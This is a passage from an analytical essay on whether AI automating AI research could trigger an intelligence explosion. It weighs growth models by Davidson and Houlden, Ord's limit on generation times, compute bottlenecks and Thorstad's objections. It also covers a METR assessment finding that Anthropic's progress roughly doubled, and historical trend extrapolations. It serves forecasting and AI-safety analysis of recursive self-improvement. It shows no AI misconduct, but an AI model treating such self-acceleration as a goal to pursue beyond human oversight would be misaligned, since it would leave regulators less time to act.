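How much progress speeds up when AI takes over research is a separate question from whether it then keeps accelerating. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. But many of these systems would duplicate one another's work, and all would need computing power for experiments, so Davidson and Houlden expect software to improve only about 8 times as fast as before, with a range of 2 to 32.

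Davidson and Houlden conclude that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The three-year result requires little acceleration after an initial speed-up. If software improved at a constant eight times its recent pace for a year, it would make eight years of software progress. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so this would equal four years of total progress. Making ten years of total progress in one year would require either continued acceleration or a much larger initial speed-up.

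Software could improve quickly even in a fizzle, where each doubling takes longer than the last. In Forethought's example, the first doubling takes a month and q is 0.7, so each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. Software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. Forethought roughly guesses that this is similar to the recent yearly pace of AI progress from all sources. This improvement would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

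### Solomonoff's four years and Ord's limit

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an earlier version of Chalmers's example in 1985, in which successive doublings of computing speed take 2, 1, ½, ¼… years and add up to four years. This corresponds to λ = 1 (researchers never duplicate work) and β = 0 (ideas never get harder to find), which makes r equal to 2. Davidson and Houlden's central values are λ = 0.6, whose effect they halve because labour is only half of what research needs, and β = 0.25. These give an r of about 1.05, so each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 50% in Solomonoff's example.

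Solomonoff's example also requires the researchers to finish each round of improvement in less and less time, without any minimum. Ord shows that no explosion can reach infinity without this. He calls the time one trip around the feedback loop takes the generation time. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

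- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the generation times have a finite total and the improvements do not, infinitely many cycles finish by a fixed date and raise capability past every level. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, even infinitely many cycles cannot raise capability by more than that total.

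For capability to become infinite in a finite time, the generation time must also shrink fast enough. Cycles of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼… years shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, however much each cycle adds. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the cycles shrink only slightly faster, but their total length is finite. Capability would then become infinite by the end of that time even if each cycle added less than the one before (1, ½, ⅓ and so on).

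Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no cycle can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test a new computer. These are the speeds after each completed doubling, compared with a steady doubling every two years:

| Years elapsed | Steady doubling | Solomonoff | Solomonoff with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
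| 3.75 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | – | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

With the minimum, computers at year 4 are 32 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast. Their speed then doubles every three months, which is exponential growth by a factor of 16 a year. By year 6, they are still about a thousand times as fast as they would have been if the doubling time had never shortened.

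Growth could be faster still if each cycle brought a larger improvement than the last. Suppose each three-month cycle adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million within fifteen months. The doubling time shrinks toward zero even though each cycle still takes three months. This growth is super-exponential, but the level remains finite at every date.

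Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could keep getting shorter indefinitely. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better method of initial training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest cycles change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. He thinks it quite plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened generation times, settle into a faster exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

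The theorem is a good reason to distrust any model that predicts a date for infinite capability, though few of the researchers who use these models expect infinite capability. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that progress could become very fast. Ord himself points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

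### Can labour replace computing power?

AI companies test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of chips. If a company had 900 times as much research labour and the same number of chips, its AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for combining labour L and computing power C into total research input R, here with equal weights, is

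R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

When σ equals 1, the formula becomes R = √(LC). The effect of 900 times as much labour depends enormously on σ:

| Elasticity σ | Increase in research input, with the same computing power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 2 | 240-fold |

If σ is below 1, the fixed computing power puts a ceiling on research input. With σ at 0.5, no amount of AI labour could more than double that input. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, which they call an important assumption.

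In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate implied that labour can readily replace computing power. A second estimate, which allowed for the growing size of the best AI models, implied that it cannot. Frontier models have grown so much that a company with many more chips than before cannot necessarily train many more of them. Which estimate is right therefore depends on whether researchers have to run their experiments near full scale.

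Forethought argues that experiments often don't need to be as large as the models they inform. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment also needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. AI systems doing research could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also concentrate on methods that need few large experiments, such as better prompts and tools.

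The history of the Transformer is evidence against this reply. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the older design grew with scale, so small experiments would have shown that it was better but not how much better it would be at large scale. Epoch AI thinks such innovations make computing power a bottleneck, and that earlier analyses of an intelligence explosion ignored them. But it also thinks some of those analyses underestimated the pace of software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely.

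Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle the question. No company has ever had 900 times as much research labour with the same chips, so both of their models extrapolate far beyond the data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* recommends targeted tests, which seems right. A company could, for example, give similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

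### Training takes time

Training a frontier model can take months, and the model cannot contribute to AI research until it is ready. But Forethought argues that researchers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can cut a run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. With this requirement, the chance of more than three years of progress in one year went from 56% to 57%, and the chance of more than ten years went from 17% to 19%. Training time therefore matters little in their model as long as companies can keep reducing it.

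If they can't, each new model has to be a much bigger improvement. Davidson and Houlden count one recent year of AI progress as a tenfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software. The size of the improvement that each new model must bring then depends on the length of a cycle:

| Length of cycle | Gain per cycle for 3 years of progress in one | Gain per cycle for 10 years of progress in one |
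|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.6-fold | 316-fold |
| 1 month | 1.8-fold | 6.8-fold |

Three years of AI progress in one year looks possible even with three-month training cycles. Ten years of progress in one year would take four successive 316-fold gains, each from better software alone, which is hard to believe. Improvements that don't require a new training run would relax this limit, but nobody knows how much progress they could produce on their own.

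### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad objects to the assumption that growth would keep accelerating until AI was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have offered very little. Chalmers, for example, assumed that a more intelligent designer always designs proportionally more intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad answers that one case from the start of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available, doesn't show whether the pattern would hold through many rounds of improvement.

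This is his best argument, and Ord's mathematics supports it. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and improvement, so measurements over a limited range can't settle the question.

Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find, and uses chips as an example. But the equation already allows for this through β, and the chip data are evidence against his conclusion. At the growth rate Bloom and colleagues report, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 19 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled a little over four times. That makes q roughly 4.5, far above the threshold, even though the productivity of chip researchers fell 18-fold. Chip progress did not explode because, for most of that time, better chips did not design their successors. Other fields have much worse records. Thorstad cites drug research,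 where a billion dollars of spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

His point about bottlenecks is stronger. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. The greatest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the original time that AI can eliminate, so eliminating half of that time can at most double the pace. This limit makes an unlimited explosion unlikely while any slow step remains, but it still allows Ord's decade of progress every year.

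Thorstad's last argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings and weather forecasts. But as Ord explains, a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The argument still matters for Davidson and Houlden's estimate, because they doubled q on the assumption that more effective compute makes AI a considerably better researcher. If the benefit is much smaller than they assumed, q falls below 1.

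The hypothesis Thorstad attacks is also much stronger than premise 4. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. If a few years of progress happened in one, that would fall well short of the explosion he rejects, but regulators would have a fraction of the time they expected. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and expect frictions to turn the growth curve into an S-curve. But they say nobody knows when those frictions would take effect, because AI has only just begun to automate AI research.

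### The quantities that decide the matter

How much AI speeds up research at first depends on how much of the research it can do and how well its labour can substitute for computing power. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the values of λ and β when AI takes over the research, and on how quickly ideas get harder to find after that. The shortest possible generation time limits how fast each round of improvement can follow the last.

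How long an acceleration could last depends on how much better software can get, which is the least certain quantity of all. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first AI able to replace all human AI researchers would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in thirty years of learning. They also list ways software might surpass the brain, such as better training material and direct communication between copies. In total, they estimate that training could become between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) times as efficient, though they admit this involves a fair amount of guesswork. In their model, ten years of progress in one year requires a limit in the upper part of that range and returns that stay favourable until software is close to that limit.

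Better measurements would help most with the initial speed-up and the generation time, which AI companies can observe directly. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report how long each generation takes, especially for the initial training of models and for later reinforcement learning. λ and β are much harder to measure precisely enough, because near the threshold a small error turns a predicted fizzle into a predicted explosion. The best estimate of q is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

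## The evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research

Anyone who uses these growth models needs to know how much AI already helps the people who develop it, and until recently outsiders could only guess. The best evidence now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. METR has much better evidence for the increase than for AI's role in it.

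### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether any bottleneck would soon prevent further acceleration. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code written, and internal surveys. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 key employees, though some especially sensitive topics were off limits.

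METR's work was not fully independent of Anthropic. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring this kind of acceleration collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on the results. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

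The unreleased models matter because a company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three recent ones, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's safety document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had already estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newer models.

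METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this result, interviews and private data, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

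A ratio like this can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If a normal rate would have been 25% higher, the acceleration would fall from 1.9-fold to 1.5-fold. The index also focuses on tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects.

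METR's central estimate is much higher than some well-informed people expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI progress would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. METR had also thought a large acceleration unlikely. Ideas get harder to find, and much of AI's progress comes from growing computing power, so a company would have to increase some other input enormously to double its overall pace.

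### From a steeper line to its cause

Anything that changed at Anthropic around October 2025 could have caused the steeper line on the chart. The ideal test would compare Anthropic with an identical company whose researchers had no AI, but no such company exists. METR instead tried to rule out explanations other than AI and checked whether the AI explanation matched what employees told it.

METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up. It also found that Anthropic's researchers used AI extensively and reported large benefits, which is consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain.

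If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would still be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. In that case, AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, AI makes progress about 1.2 times as fast if the true acceleration is only 1.3-fold, and about 2.1 times as fast if it is threefold. These figures assume AI gave no help in the earlier period. Programmers at AI companies were already using AI tools in 2024, so the full effect of AI is probably a little larger.

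Ruling out one cause leaves many others, including better training data, new training methods and more or better researchers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered the most interesting rival explanation this November, in a response to METR posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. nostalgebraist points out that the rough doubling of the industry's pace in 2024, when companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which put it ahead of everyone else for a while. Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast.

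Anthropic may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. Nobody attributes OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to AI agents doing its research, because the agents of that time were not good enough. If a company can double its pace without help from AI, the fact that Anthropic did so while using a lot of AI is weaker evidence than it seems that AI caused the speed-up.

This account fits the public data well. It explains why the two companies' scores began rising faster at different times, and why the industry's best score has not sped up a second time. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI, so if AI were the main cause at Anthropic, we would expect a second speed-up at OpenAI too. So far there is little sign of one, though OpenAI's unreleased models could be further ahead than its public scores suggest. METR's finding about training compute is also consistent with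 this account, because a company could shift computing power from initial training to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster than before.

METR partly concedes the point. It thinks other causes played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, but that AI's contribution has grown since then. Yet METR puts the current pace at about twice the old one, close to the average for the whole year. If AI's contribution grew during the year and the total hardly changed, the contribution from other causes must have shrunk by about as much. That could have happened, because a new training method often yields its easiest gains first, but it would be a convenient coincidence.

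The two explanations imply different trends for 2027. If Anthropic is getting a late boost from reinforcement learning, its line should stay straight at the new slope or flatten. If its models are causing most of the acceleration, its line should keep bending upward as they improve, and OpenAI's should start to bend upward too.

### The missing evidence

METR saw data that might settle the matter, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

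The redactions weaken the claim about AI's role more than the claim about the pace. Outsiders can roughly check the pace using released models, although they disagree about the result. nostalgebraist sees the change in pace in Epoch's ordinary index, while the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, thinks it appears only when unreleased models are included. Outsiders cannot check the cause without the records of computing power, staffing and algorithms that Anthropic kept private.

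Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

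This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but it doesn't rule out showing the evidence to someone outside the company. thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. A less confrontational option is to let a body such as the AI Security Institute read the full report of about 100 pages and say publicly whether it agrees. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace. That would help if it included the missing data, but a second summary from the company would not be an independent check.

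### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic had already rated the risk from automated research as "low" in its August 2026 risk report, which covers the period to 15 July. It was less confident in this rating than before because its best tests had become too easy for its models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists. The company found that its models were improving at an increasing rate, but not at twice the rate before AI assistance, which was the threshold in its safety policy.

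METR read both the public version of the report and a private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the policy's early warning threshold. It also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. After reading the November assessment, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that in her view Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

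Whether the threshold has been met may depend on its wording. In April, Anthropic described the test as a sustained doubling attributable to AI. On METR's central estimates, the overall pace has doubled but AI's own contribution is closer to 1.7-fold, which would fall just short. Such a threshold is very hard to apply because it requires separating AI's effect from everything else, and even METR could offer only a rough guess after eleven weeks with the data.

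In September, Anthropic published a different measure, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. This share doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly, research would be only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast if people took as long as before over the rest. Most of a doubling in pace would therefore have to come from the work that people still lead. This is consistent with what METR was told, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

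OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. But in OpenAI's October figures, AI succeeded at only 35% of research tasks that take people four to eight hours. It presumably fails at most tasks that take days, so it meets the definition only if "can do" means "sometimes succeeds at". A human intern with that record would need close supervision, but copies of the AI are cheap, so a researcher can give the same problem to several of them and keep the best result.

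These figures are hard to compare directly because Anthropic tracks who leads the work, OpenAI tracks how often AI finishes a task, and METR measures how quickly the resulting models improve. METR's measure is the most relevant to premise 4, because AI could lead a lot of research that barely improves the next model.

### How twelvefold productivity becomes twofold progress

Anthropic's employees describe a much larger effect. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, those using its most capable internal model estimated in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double the estimate employees had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them quickly and with little thought.

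People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, and programmers have had practice with it, so it may no longer slow them down. METR tried to find out with a new experiment in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The results probably understate the benefit, since the programmers who valued AI most were the most likely to stay away.

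METR had also criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. In its May 2026 review of the company's previous risk report, METR wrote that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because it had too few participants, its questions were too coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers.

Employees who report their speedup honestly and accurately could still give a misleading number, because AI changes which tasks people do. Anthropic's own 2025 study found that employees would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken twelve hours by hand. She was 12 times as fast, but if she would never have spent twelve hours on that chart, it was worth less than twelve hours of her time,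 and perhaps not much more than one.

Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, used this fact to estimate what Anthropic's output of code implies. Each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Treating the two like labor and computing power, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, gives

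research output = √(code × other work)

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output increases by √8, or about 2.8.

This result hardly changes if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would cut coding to about 17% of their day. To produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, and their total output would be 2.7 times as large. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend more time coding, so a speed-up of less than fivefold would be enough, and output would be 2.9 times as large. The result depends far more on how useful the extra code is. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same purpose. If half the code researchers now produce is padding, useful code has increased only fourfold and output only doubles.

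Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of research rises with labor to the power 0.55, so 2.8 times as much labor makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Finally, Davidson and Houlden attribute only about half of recent AI progress to research on software, and the rest to growing computing power, which AI researchers don't directly speed up. Applying these steps in order gives:

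| Starting claim | Each researcher's total output | Speed of software research | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much code | 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 12 times as fast, but only at coding | 3.5× | 2.0× | 1.5× |
| 12 times as productive at everything | 12× | 3.9× | 2.5× |

So even if the October polls were exactly right, and every researcher at Anthropic were 12 times as productive at every part of the job, overall progress would be about two and a half times as fast. METR's estimate of 1.9 lies between the rows of the table, which makes it believable but doesn't confirm it, because each step rests on a guess and small changes to the exponent affect the result. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept his part of the calculation. One thinks wordy and low-value code could account for much of the eightfold increase.

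### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In the growth models, self-sustaining feedback requires a returns parameter of at least 1.

METR's November findings don't contradict this. They describe a large initial speed-up at a company whose computing power was still growing quickly, and a one-time doubling can happen whether the returns parameter is above or below the threshold for an explosion. But the doubling understates the speed-up in software. If computing power supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and did not accelerate, software must now be improving about three times as fast for the total to double. That is well below the eightfold increase Davidson and Houlden expect once AI replaces human researchers entirely,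 but people still direct most of the research.

Cunningham's conclusion is therefore probably still right, but by a smaller margin. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, and it sees a serious risk of further acceleration. But it says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in its current view. According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on a measurement of how much AI helps people, which doesn't show how soon AI could do without them.

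Naam objects that if AI were transforming AI research, it should be getting much better at real research tasks. He reads OpenAI's internal data as showing far slower progress on these tasks than on benchmarks.

METR's assessment doesn't answer most of this objection. It covers a different company, and its main measure consists of the well-specified tasks that Naam considers unrepresentative. METR says it is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work.

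However, Naam's data are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research, because they count how often AI finishes a task by itself. A researcher who splits a day's work into twenty pieces, gives fifteen to an AI and fixes the three it gets wrong may finish hours early, even if the AI would have failed at the whole job. According to METR, most of Anthropic's speedup came from this kind of help. Slow progress in reliability is better evidence about when AI could do research without people, and METR found only "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

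## How far a trend can be extended into the future

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in *Science*. They had fitted it to 24 estimates from the time of Christ to the 1950s, with a typical error of about 7%. According to the formula, population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date.

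The formula was

N = 179/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is population in billions and t is the date in years. This is hyperbolic growth with a returns parameter of about 2, as in Kremer's model, and the reasoning was similar. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people who can communicate work together against nature, so a larger population grows faster. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date. These are the formula's values for the middle of each year:

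| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |

For three decades the forecast looked too cautious. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. But women had begun to have fewer children, and the average fell from about five in 1960 to about 2.3 by 2020. By then the formula required population to grow by more than 15% a year, but the actual rate was about 1%.

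The growth rate fell below the rate the formula predicted in the 1970s, but the total did not fall below its predicted level until the 1990s. Anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change about twenty years late.

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a standard error of only five and a half years, but this assumes that their formula will continue to hold. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, which made the forecast seem to be getting more accurate. However, *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well.

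### Exponential or S-curve?

With AI, the usual question is whether exponential growth will continue or level off, and early data hardly help to answer it. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A doubling time that starts at seven months lengthens like this:

| Share of ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Growth still possible |
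|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 months | 100-fold |
| 5% | 7.4 months | 20-fold |
| 10% | 7.8 months | 10-fold |
| 20% | 8.8 months | 5-fold |
| 50% | 14 months | 2-fold |

Real estimates average over several doublings, which makes the slowdown even harder to detect. A quantity that climbs from 2.5% to 20% of its ceiling doubles three times, and takes only about 10% longer than an exponential would. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 18% below the central estimate to 23% above it. METR's chart would therefore look much as it does now whether time horizons were already at a fifth of their ceiling or only at a millionth of it.

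Fitting an S-curve to the data doesn't solve the problem, because small measurement errors can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Suppose a quantity started at 1, has a ceiling of 100, and would have reached 10 by now if its growth had been purely exponential. Its true value is 9.2. An observer who knows the initial growth rate exactly, but measures today's value 5% too low, will calculate a ceiling of 61. If the measurement is 5% too high, the calculated ceiling is about 235. If it is 10% too high, the calculation gives no ceiling. Modis's S-curve for American internet use, for example, had far too low a ceiling.

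### Chips and airliners

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, used about six years of data on computer chips to forecast the next ten. He predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, to about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and chip makers kept up roughly that pace for another four decades.

Airliner speeds rose quickly for about two decades and then levelled off. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 km/h and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900 km/h. If speeds had kept growing at that rate, airliners would now fly at roughly 20,000 km/h, but they still cruise at about 900 km/h.

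Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so each passenger needed far more fuel, and few people would pay for the extra speed. Sonic booms also kept Concorde from flying fast over land. In chip making, by contrast, smaller transistors were also cheaper and used less power for decades. Revenue from each generation of chips could therefore fund the next, even as the research took more and more people.

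A forecaster in 1960 could not have told from the two curves which trend would last. The forecaster would have done better to ask what the next doubling would cost and who would want to buy it.

### A test on 53 technologies

Two examples prove little, since anyone can pick a trend that lasted or one that stopped. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies. They extended the trends from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared the forecasts with what happened.

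Their model has the logarithm of cost, y, change each year by a constant trend μ plus a random shock n:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The shocks are permanent, as in Roodman's model of world output, so a shortage that makes solar panels more expensive this year raises the forecast price for every later year.

Errors grow with the horizon for two reasons. Shocks accumulate, and any mistake in the estimate of μ counts again every year. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster has m years of past changes to learn from, the standard error of a forecast τ years ahead is

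K√(τ + τ²/m)

With a five-year record, the forecast error is about three times as large five years ahead as one year ahead, and about nine times as large twenty years ahead. With a fifty-year record, the twenty-year error is only about five times the one-year error. Farmer and Lafond's model fit the actual errors well once they also let part of each shock carry over into the next period, which makes long forecasts even less certain.

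After this adjustment, the errors for many different technologies followed the same distribution, so a forecaster can attach probabilities to a trend. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond gave only a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Some trends in their data broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Experts have sometimes done much worse. For several decades they underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

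This is good evidence for extending trends a few years, though it probably makes the method look slightly more reliable than it is. A technology has to survive for years before anyone can compile a record of its costs, so the data are likely to omit early failures. AI time horizons also grow several-fold a year, far faster than solar modules got cheaper, so the same proportional error in the trend produces a much larger error in the forecast.

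How far a trend can be extended also depends on what drives it. Under Moore's law, costs fall exponentially with time, while under Wright's law they fall with the total amount ever produced. An earlier test, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found that Moore's law forecast almost as well as Wright's. If production grows exponentially, the two laws make nearly the same prediction, so past data can't show whether a technology improves with time or with effort. AI companies have increased their effort enormously every year. If progress depends on effort, it will depart from a trend plotted against time when the growth in their spending changes.

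### Sixteen hours, extended

By May 2026 the best models had reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, the limit of METR's tasks. This is where two plausible doubling times lead from there:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 128 hours (about 3 working weeks) | 1,024 hours (about 6 months of work) |
| 7 months | 53 hours (a little over a week) | 172 hours (about a month of work) |

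After two years, the forecast horizons differ sixfold, but the forecast dates for month-long tasks differ by only ten months. Models reach a 172-hour horizon after about 14 months at the faster doubling rate and after 24 months at the slower one.

A gradual slowdown would not change the projection much either. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 25% longer than the one before, the horizon would still reach 256 hours after 23 months. Growth would have to slow sharply and soon to keep the horizon below a working week for two years.

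### What could bend the curve

The obvious candidates are the things AI companies have to buy. Epoch AI examined them in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), at a time when the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that this could probably continue until 2030 and end with a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used. Epoch AI's estimates suggest how each input could get in the way:

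- Electric power was the tightest limit. A single site could probably get between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030, and companies would have to spread larger runs over several sites.
- Chip factories could probably supply a run several times larger than that, limited mainly by the capacity to package chips and make fast memory for them.
- Data was the most uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, although images, video and text written by AI could extend the supply.
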